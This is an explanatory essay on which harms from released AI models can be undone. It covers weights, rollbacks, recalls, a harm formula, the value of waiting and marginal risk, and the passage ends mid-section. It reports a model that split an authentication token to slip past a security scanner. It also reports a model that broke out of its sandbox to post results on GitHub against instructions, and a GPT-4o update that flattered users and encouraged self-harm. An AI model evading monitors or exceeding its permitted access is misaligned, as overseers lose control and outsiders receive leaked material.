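# Which harms from released AI models can be undone and which cannot

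## What it means to undo a harm from an AI model

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually release them before they know everything the models will do. They watch how people use the models and repair faults as they find them. Some of the harm from a fault stops when it is repaired, some continues, and some has already happened by the time anyone notices. Reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo such harm. It depends on both the fault and how the model reached its users.

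### Models, weights and access

A modern AI model consists mostly of a large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the weights by training the model, a long computation over huge amounts of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with contributions from more than a hundred experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

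With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a hosting company runs, and users send their requests there. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A company may offer a closed model only through a chat application or let programmers call it from their own software, and some developers of open-weight models also publish their training code and data.

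For undoing harm, the most important distinction is whether a model is hosted or downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to set access to a model according to its capabilities, lists what a host can still do after release: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

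Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It can add a skill, such as drafting legal documents in a minority language, or undo the earlier training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, without changing its weights. Distillation is training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or making payments, often with little human oversight.

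### Four things that "fixed" can mean

In an invented case, a company releases an assistant that small businesses use to pay their bills. The assistant reads an invoice and fills in the payment form, but on invoices with a certain layout it swaps two digits of the account number, and the money goes to a stranger. Five days later a customer complains. The company finds the fault and announces that it has fixed it.

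The company most likely means that it has stopped the fault from recurring. It has issued a patch, a change to the model or its surrounding safeguards, and the assistant now copies account numbers from invoices correctly for every customer on the company's servers.

Recalling the source of the harm is a separate job from patching it. Some businesses had downloaded the assistant and still run the faulty version. Others had saved the wrong account number as a regular payee, so their banking software still pays the stranger every week without the assistant's help. The patch helps neither group. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act covers part of this difference. It defines a "recall" as getting a system back from the organisations that already have it, or disabling it there, and a "withdrawal" as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. (Outside the statute,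 people mostly use "withdrawal" for any ending of access to a model, whether temporary or permanent.) Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that hosts its own model can do all of that from its own servers, but one that has published the weights can comply only in part, because the remaining copies belong to people it may not be able to identify.

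Restoring the earlier state also means returning the money already sent to the right accounts. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of mistakes by AI agents, sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. The misdirected payments meet only the first requirement, since the bank has records of every transfer. The business cannot take the money back from a stranger's account on its own, and the stranger has received it and may have spent it.

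Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same systems, gives the example of a command that deletes a database, so the system has to save a copy before running it. The design has no way to reverse a payment or an email to an outsider, so it holds such actions back until the other agents' work can no longer conflict with them.

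The company can try to compensate for what it cannot restore. It can refund the lost payments and perhaps the late fees. But if the fault caused a business to miss its payroll and lose its two best employees, compensation would not return those employees to the business.

Lawyers have long distinguished between stopping a harm, reversing it and compensating for it. The *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require a state that breaks international law first to stop the wrongful act and, where circumstances call for it, to guarantee that it will not happen again. The state must then restore the situation that existed before and pay for any remaining damage. If neither restoration nor money can make good an injury, the state owes an acknowledgement or an apology. These rules apply to states, not software companies, but their order is sensible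 because compensation covers only what restoration cannot. The United Nations (2012) took a stricter view of money in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a guide for businesses. In judging whether a harm can be remedied, the guide counts financial compensation only so far as it can return people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

A harm can be undone in one sense but not in another, as OpenAI's response to a faulty update shows. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI rolled the model back to an earlier version. This stopped the harm from recurring and, because OpenAI held the weights, also dealt with its source, but it could do nothing about the conversations people had already had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight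 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the rollback with the case of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, for which no rollback was available.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents might change course in the middle of a task, draws a similar distinction between the information an agent has accumulated and the changes it has made to the outside world. An operator can always cut the information back to an earlier point, but can reverse the outside changes only in part. The same applies to models generally, because old versions of software are fairly easy to keep, while most things outside the software have no saved version to restore.

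### Why reversibility comes in degrees

For this subject, a harm is best defined as irreversible if no available action can restore the earlier state with a bearable sacrifice. A strict definition would cover every loss and so couldn't distinguish one from another. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversibility* (2010), any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. A business that gets its money back, for example, has still spent a week without it. Which actions are available and which sacrifices are bearable are both matters of degree, and people will disagree about them.

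Environmental science has had the same problem for longer. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that relied on these concepts and found that only about a quarter defined them. It also found two senses of irreversibility in use. In the categorical sense, a change can never be reversed, as with the extinction of a species, while in the relative sense it can't be reversed within the period people care about, although it might be in ten thousand years. AI models can cause both kinds of harm. A death is categorically irreversible. The misdirected payment is a relative case, because whether it can be reversed in time depends on how soon someone acts. The bank may be able to stop the transfer on the first afternoon, but a month later the business may need a court order,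 and a judgment that takes three years would come too late to pay this month's wages.

A harm can be reversible in principle but cost too much to be worth reversing. Few people would spend 5,000 dollars on lawyers to recover an 80-dollar payment. The *Draft Articles* release a state from the duty of restoration if the burden would be "out of all proportion" to the benefit of restoring what was damaged rather than paying compensation. That exception seems right for an 80-dollar loss, but much less obviously right for damage to someone's health or reputation. The EU's legislators evidently shared this concern. Under *Article 7* of the AI Act, when the Commission decides whether to add a use to the list of high-risk ones, it must consider how easily someone can correct or reverse the AI system's outcomes with the technical means available. But an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental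 rights never counts as easily reversible.

Finally, whether a harm can be undone depends on who holds the copies of the model, document or image. If one company holds the only copy, it can act within hours. If a few hosting platforms hold the copies, they can still do a good deal by cooperating. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which makes it much harder for casual misusers to get. A takedown does not stop a determined person who has already saved the file.

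Someone who has a copy of a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, takes at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Someone who wants to misuse the model but doesn't have that money has to rent the chips from a company, which could in principle refuse. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer, so a much larger share of the people who have a copy can use it.

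### Adding up the harm

A little arithmetic helps to show why the speed of a fix, which companies like to advertise, is only part of the matter. Call the total harm H and write

H = rF + qrL

Here r is the harm per day while the fault is active, and F is the number of days until the fix, so rF is the harm done before the fix. The second term is the residual harm, which continues after the fix because the fix does not reach its source. In that term, q is the share of the daily harm that the fix fails to reach, and L is the number of days that share lasts.

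If the assistant with the swapped digits misdirects 100 payments a day and the company takes five days to fix it, then r = 100 and F = 5. If the fix reaches everything, q = 0, so the second term is zero and the total is 100 × 5 = 500 misdirected payments.

Now suppose a fifth of the wrong payments come from downloaded copies and saved payees, which the patch doesn't touch, and continue for a year. Then q = 0.2 and L = 365. The first term is still 500. The second is 0.2 × 100 × 365 = 7,300, so the total is 7,800. The harm is more than fifteen times as large, even though the company was just as quick and its fix stopped four fifths of the wrong payments.

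If the company had made its fix after one day instead of five, the total would have fallen only from 7,800 to 7,400. If it had instead halved the share it could not reach, from 20% to 10%, the total would have fallen to 4,150. The residual harm exceeds the initial harm once qL is larger than F, which takes 25 days when a fifth of the harm is out of reach. Over a full year, a fix that misses just 1.4% of the daily harm allows about as much harm as the fault caused in its first five days.

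In all of these cases, a fix of the first kind can only keep the total from growing. Even when q is zero, the first 500 payments are still in strangers' accounts when the company announces success, and undoing that harm requires restoration or compensation, with the difficulties of each.

The formula is crude because it assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate and that every unit of harm is equally bad. This is reasonable for misdirected payments but not for a single catastrophe, where all the damage may happen on the second day and a fix on the fifth would be too late. Residual harm also doesn't usually stay constant for a year and then stop. Businesses notice the wrong payee one by one, so L is best read as the average time that a leftover source of harm survives. For dangerous knowledge that has spread widely, nobody can put a sensible upper limit on L.

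### Three positions on release

Much of the disagreement over how to release AI models comes from different guesses about r, q and L, and about how much anyone can learn about them beforehand. One camp holds that developers should release models and repair them in use, because real users expose faults that no laboratory test would have found. A second holds that developers should determine whether a model is safe before any release they cannot take back, since they can still choose to release it later if they wait. A third would judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds given what people could already do without it.

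## The case for releasing models and repairing them in use

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to improve the safeguards and the next model. It gave its reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It planned to release weaker versions first and learn from them while the stakes were still fairly low.

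### How the argument runs

Testing before release can miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations, a company that tries out 10,000 conversations before release has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. In a million conversations with real users, the fault would appear about ten times.

A bigger test would help only partly, because testers also have to guess the conditions of use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

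OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first allowed only limited, monitored internal use, and the model still did things that existing tests had not caught. In one case, while the model was trying to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem, a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them at the moment of use, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

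The second step in the argument is that developers can learn from early failures while the harm is still small. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and it added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion. The episode is good evidence that a company can learn from a failure in use. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, since the replays covered only situations that OpenAI already knew about.

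Third, people adapt better to gradual change than to sudden change. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a slow transition gives the public and its institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. For example, if early models write poor essays, schools can change their exams before better models arrive. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote more broadly that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability".

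Finally, if developers keep improving their models in private, the public eventually faces several years of progress at once, and the developers learn nothing from use in the meantime. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrived in a single leap, it would make sense to treat today's systems with exaggerated caution as practice for that moment. The company now expects a continuous series of improvements, in which each system is the best source of lessons about the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

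This step works only if training continues during the wait. If developers stopped training as well as releasing, no jump would build up. OpenAI does not reject that option entirely. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that an international body should be able to coordinate a slowdown in development when safety work and society need time to catch up. (Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist.)

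### The staged release of GPT-2

The early precedent is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, when it was unusual for a language model to write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. In May the company settled on a staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects between releases. The first version had 124 million parameters (roughly the same thing as weights). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

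OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave unreleased versions of GPT-2 to outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small final increase made the company more inclined to publish the full model. In a staged release, measurements at one stage are meant to inform the decision about the next.

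Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the project, reported that people had discussed misusing the model but that monitoring had found no instance of misuse. The company acknowledged that skilled groups would be hard to observe.

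Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though nobody had yet published a full-size version.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is a good precedent for releasing models gradually, but it offers little support for repairing them afterward. OpenAI published weights at every stage and could not take them back. If a propaganda campaign using the model had come to light in June, the company could have cancelled the August release, but the May version would have stayed in circulation. No such campaign came to light, so the staged release never tested a repair.

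OpenAI and its former staff disagree about the lesson of GPT-2. The company's 2025 statement treated its original decision on the model as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who is credited on the GPT-2 announcement, replied that the gradual release had already been iterative deployment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* recounts. His more serious charge, which Fortune (2025) reported, was that the new account subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Altman has since called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" while crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. But the harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew the outcome in February 2019 and the gradual release delayed the full model by only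 nine months.

### Resilience and the pace of social change

Work by researchers outside the companies also supports the third step. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast the transformation happens. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They think the company leaders who predict a century of progress in a few years often overlook such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject the opposite attitude, which treats existing institutions as fixed and expects technology to fit around them.

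Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, not only models that behave well, and they call resilience the most neglected of these defences. Altman and Pachocki use "resilience" to mean everything that helps a society anticipate disruptions from AI, withstand them and recover. They compare AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial once societies added seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests.

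Resilience can reduce harms that a patch cannot. In the invented case of the payment assistant, the patch did not help businesses that had downloaded the faulty version. A bank that checks the payee's name against the account number would stop most of the misdirected payments, whichever copy of the assistant had filled in the form. Such a check lowers r, the daily harm in the formula for total harm, without anyone having to find the remaining copies.

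The same reasoning also supports releasing models more slowly. If organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to build defences against each new model. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, arguing that people find destructive uses of a new technology more easily than constructive ones, and that society has lost its ability to absorb the resulting shocks consistently. If they are right, small steps help only if society has time to recover between them.

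### Whether failures are early, small and correctable

The case for repair in use assumes that someone will notice a failure early, that the failure will be small, and that the developer can apply the lesson to models it has already released. In the formula, these assumptions mean that F is short, r is low and q is close to zero.

People notice some faults much sooner than others. A customer whose payment goes missing will complain, but a criminal who gets useful help from a model won't. Wide release also makes rare faults happen more often, even as it helps reveal them. If a severe failure occurs once in 100 million conversations, a trial with a million conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A public service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce it about once a day.

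Whether failures stay small depends on how capable the models are. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that as models take on longer tasks, the failures that tests miss "may carry greater consequences". In 2023 it promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* adds that studying real systems can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the 2023 promise to an imaginary promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is unkind, but it identifies a real weakness, which is that the company that earns money from a release also decides when releases have become too dangerous.

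A telling example of the limits of correction comes from OpenAI's own defence of iterative deployment. During an internal evaluation, a long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

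The leaked method was a harmless way to train models faster. But OpenAI could not take the information back, even though it held the only copy of the model, had restricted its use to a monitored internal trial and acted quickly.

With open weights, a developer can apply what it learns to its next model but cannot make anyone update the copies they have downloaded. OpenAI accepts part of this point in its 2025 statement, which says that before sharing the weights of increasingly capable models, a developer should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including by fine-tuning.

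### Gradual access and monitoring

Developers mainly respond by widening access in stages, so that the first failures happen among few users and under close monitoring. With a closed model, they can also pause a release or roll it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The 2025 statement mentions stricter options for more dangerous systems, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing only tools the model has developed.

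OpenAI followed this pattern in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Only businesses could use it at first (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Anthropic similarly gave a limited group access to its Mythos model, then two months later released an equally powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to its paying customers, according to OODAloop's *Anthropic releases Mythos-like AI model to the public*. Anthropic said new safeguards, which block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, made the wider release possible.

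Anthropic started with strict safeguards and then relaxed them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the September update would cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. The less restricted Mythos 5.1 remained available only to vetted partners. Starting strict is sensible for a closed model because the developer can loosen overly cautious rules later, and the harm in the meantime is mostly that people with legitimate questions get worse answers.

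These interventions also create commercial pressure, however. One company founder told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them. Release stages have also become shorter. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. In 2026 Anthropic went from restricted to general access in two months, and OpenAI was bringing GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide about a month after Astra launched for businesses only. A month of monitored use can reveal a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, if there are enough conversations, but not a harm that takes six months to develop in a single user.

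## The case for settling safety before an irreversible release

Monitoring a model's use reveals faults, but a developer can protect people from them only if it can still act on what it learns. The second camp therefore wants stronger evidence of safety before a developer takes a step it cannot undo. Someone can hold this view without believing the model is dangerous, because being able to decide later is valuable in itself.

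### The value of keeping an option open

Economists first worked out this argument for the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studied irreversible development, and Claude Henry published the same idea that year. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. The income from crops is fairly predictable, but it is uncertain whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. The owner can preserve the forest now and still clear it once scientists know more, but cannot undo clearing it. The quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying the irreversible step. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and the owner can learn something by waiting.

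In a hypothetical AI release, a safe model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but causes a loss of 60 in the second unless the developer withdraws it. The developer learns between the two periods whether the model is dangerous.

If the developer can withdraw the model, it gets 10 in the first period and has an 80% chance of another 10 in the second, so the release is worth 10 + 8 = 18. If the developer cannot withdraw the model, it also faces a 20% chance of losing 60, so the release is worth 10 + 8 − 12 = 6. If the developer waits, it gets nothing in the first period and releases the model in the second only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 8.

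Waiting is therefore better than the irreversible release, even though the release has a positive expected value. An analyst who compared releasing now only with never releasing, 6 against 0, would approve the release and lose an average of 2 relative to waiting. If the developer can withdraw the model, waiting is a mistake, because it gives up 10 and gains nothing in return.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on the irreversible step. The tax equals the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. A developer that waited and learned nothing would expect to lose 4 (8 − 12) by releasing in the second period, so it would not release and would get 0. Waiting and learning is worth 8, so the tax is 8, which turns the apparent gain of 6 into a loss of 2.

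Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong. In the example, releasing at once is right whenever the first-period benefit of 10 exceeds the expected damage, which is 60 times the probability of danger. The break-even probability is therefore one in six, or about 17%. At 15%, the irreversible release is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 8.5, but at 20% waiting is better. Probably no one could estimate the danger of a new model precisely enough to tell 15% from 20%.

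Many withdrawals work only in part, which may be enough for a moderate harm but far from enough for a severe one. If q is again the share of the damage that withdrawal fails to prevent, the release is worth 18 − 12q, which is better than waiting as long as withdrawal prevents more than a sixth of the damage. If the damage would be 600 instead of 60, withdrawal has to prevent more than eleven twelfths of it.

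### When only use reveals the danger

The example assumed that the developer learns the truth whether or not it releases the model. Supporters of repair in use would deny this. If the danger shows up only in use, a developer that waits learns nothing, and waiting is worth 0. The irreversible release is still worth 6, so it is the better choice.

Fisher and Hanemann accept this objection, which other economists had raised against the original argument. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the reason for extra caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces information. Fisher and Hanemann focus on how often that happens. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off California is worth exploiting, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's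 plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think the forest is the more typical case when the uncertainty is about environmental damage.

Some of an AI model's dangers can be measured before release, while others are hard to assess until people use it. A developer can test in private whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but it cannot easily find out how millions of people will come to rely on the model, or how a hospital's patients will differ from the test data, as they did with Epic's sepsis tool. Delaying a release helps most with dangers that tests can measure, and only if someone runs the tests.

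Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to get the information. An exploratory well, for example, is much smaller than an oilfield. Similarly, a developer can host a model for a tenth of its eventual users and publish the weights only if the trial reveals no danger. If the trial always reveals whether the model is dangerous, the developer gets 1 in the first period and an expected 8 in the second, or 9 in total.

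| Choice | Value if tests reveal the danger during the wait | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release that the developer can withdraw | 18 | 18 |
| Irreversible release | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting | 8 | 0 |
| Hosted trial with a tenth of users, then publication if safe | 9 | 9 |

The revocable trial beats both waiting and irreversible release in either column, but only if it is good at detecting dangerous models. If it misses half of them, the developer has a 10% chance of publishing one, the expected damage is 6, and the small trial is worth only 3. Hosting the model for everyone in the first period would then be worth 10 + 8 − 6 = 12. A bigger trial looks better here partly because the example includes no harm in the first period. If users could be harmed during the trial, a small one would limit how many were.

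### Control becomes harder as a technology spreads

In the example, a developer either can or cannot withdraw a model. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that control weakens with time. He wrote that early on, people could still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

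*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, too many other things depended on the car to change it easily. Politics makes change harder still, because groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct effective control, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

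The dilemma is awkward for both camps because it suggests that repair will come late and that nobody can fully prove safety early. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense. For an AI developer, this supports hosting a model before publishing it more than it supports keeping the model in the laboratory until someone has proved it safe.

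Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be. In the two-period example, the ability to withdraw is worth 12 (18 minus 6) when the chance of danger is 20%, but it would be worth only 0.6 if the chance were 1%. A developer that had to give up 5 to keep this ability should keep it in the first case but not in the second.

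Croy is right about this, but the point matters less than it seems to, because some technologies' effects are easier to predict than others'. As Croy notes, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. A new language model also has predecessors, so its developer usually knows a fair amount about its likely misuse, though less about any ability that no earlier model had.

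### Failures that leave nobody to learn from them

All these calculations assume that somebody survives a mistake and learns from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this assumption fails for the worst risks. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people can recover. Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal crash is a terminal one. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. It would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

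Bostrom observed that people learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters such as Bhopal by trial and error. These disasters happened many times, and the survivors changed their habits and institutions. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or none who could recover what they had lost, so people have to foresee such risks and act in advance rather than wait to see what goes wrong. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent AI whose makers mistakenly give it a goal that leads it to destroy humanity.

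A revocable trial doesn't solve this problem if the trial itself could cause the catastrophe, or if the AI could prevent its own withdrawal. The danger can also begin before a public release. An OpenAI model found a hole in its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub during an internal evaluation.

Some people at the time worried that the first test of an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom counts that test as the first human-made existential risk. A small trial explosion could not have settled the matter safely, but physicists could calculate beforehand whether such a reaction was possible. AI developers have no comparably reliable theory for calculating what a much more capable system will do, which makes it harder both to prove safety in advance and to rule out a failed trial.

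Bostrom's argument does not show that any particular model poses an existential risk, and smaller failures may give warning before an existential one. But the argument also applies to smaller harms that are irreversible. After a model contributes to someone's death, the developer can protect other users but cannot reverse the death.

### Proposals for more evidence before open release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies this caution to open weights. It would set the test results that trigger extra precautions more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards and restricted access can reduce some of the risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. Stricter rules would burden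 Z.AI's own releases, so its support is more persuasive than a closed-model competitor's would be. The framework leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI, citing no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer has not shown that a system is safe, or if others can remove its safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access its tier permits or moves provisionally to a stricter tier until the developer provides the evidence. The developer has to test whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, which a hosted trial of the original model may never reveal. Independent bodies would assign the tiers.

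The same proposal would bar the public from downloading models at or near the frontier of capability. The value of keeping options open does not by itself support making such a rule permanent. In the OECD's forest example, waiting is better than promising to preserve the forest forever, because an owner who waits can still choose preservation later. Similarly, delaying a model's release is usually better than ruling it out forever. Since the proposal's top tier follows the frontier, a model could presumably move to a lower tier as newer ones overtake it.

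The two-period example also shows roughly how much evidence to require. With a first-period benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 60, releasing at once beats waiting if the chance of danger is below one in six. If the possible loss is 6,000, the chance must be below one in 600. A test that can lower the estimated chance of danger to 1% would be enough in the first case but not the second.

### What delay costs

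Delay can also cause permanent losses. If a model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, a six-month delay leads to about 500 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. A government that postpones action avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of that damage is irreversible.

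In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this objection further than most. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient may get a better surgeon by waiting, but may also die first.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he assumes they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

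(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to about 33%.

If safety research lowers the risk over time, Bostrom finds that some delay is often best, though usually less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if it improves fast and waiting gains little if it hardly improves. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

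In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now. He notes that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

The objection is much weaker against a delay in publishing weights than against a delay in all use of a model. Researchers looking for a treatment can use a hosted model in the meantime. The delay most affects people whom hosting serves badly, such as a hospital that cannot send patient data elsewhere or a clinic without a reliable internet connection. If hosting provides 9 of the 10 units of benefit in the first period, postponing publication loses 1 unit. Hosting first and publishing later if the model proves safe is then worth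 9 + 8 = 17, compared with 6 for publishing at once.

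## The case for judging a release by what it adds

In the two-period example, if one developer waits, nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model. The third camp thinks this assumption is often false. If a rival will publish a similar model next month, a developer that holds back for a year prevents only one month of harm, even if its own release could never have been undone. This camp therefore cares more about how much a release changes than about whether the developer can take the model back.

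### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for estimating a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to existing dangers, and applied them to fake sexual images of real people.

The analyst first names a specific threat and the people behind it, in this case individuals who make such images of acquaintances or public figures. The analyst then finds out how much of the harm already happens without open-weight models. People had long been able to make these images with Photoshop, and had used one Telegram bot with older techniques to make more than 100,000 of them. Third, the analyst lists existing defences, such as platforms taking the images down.

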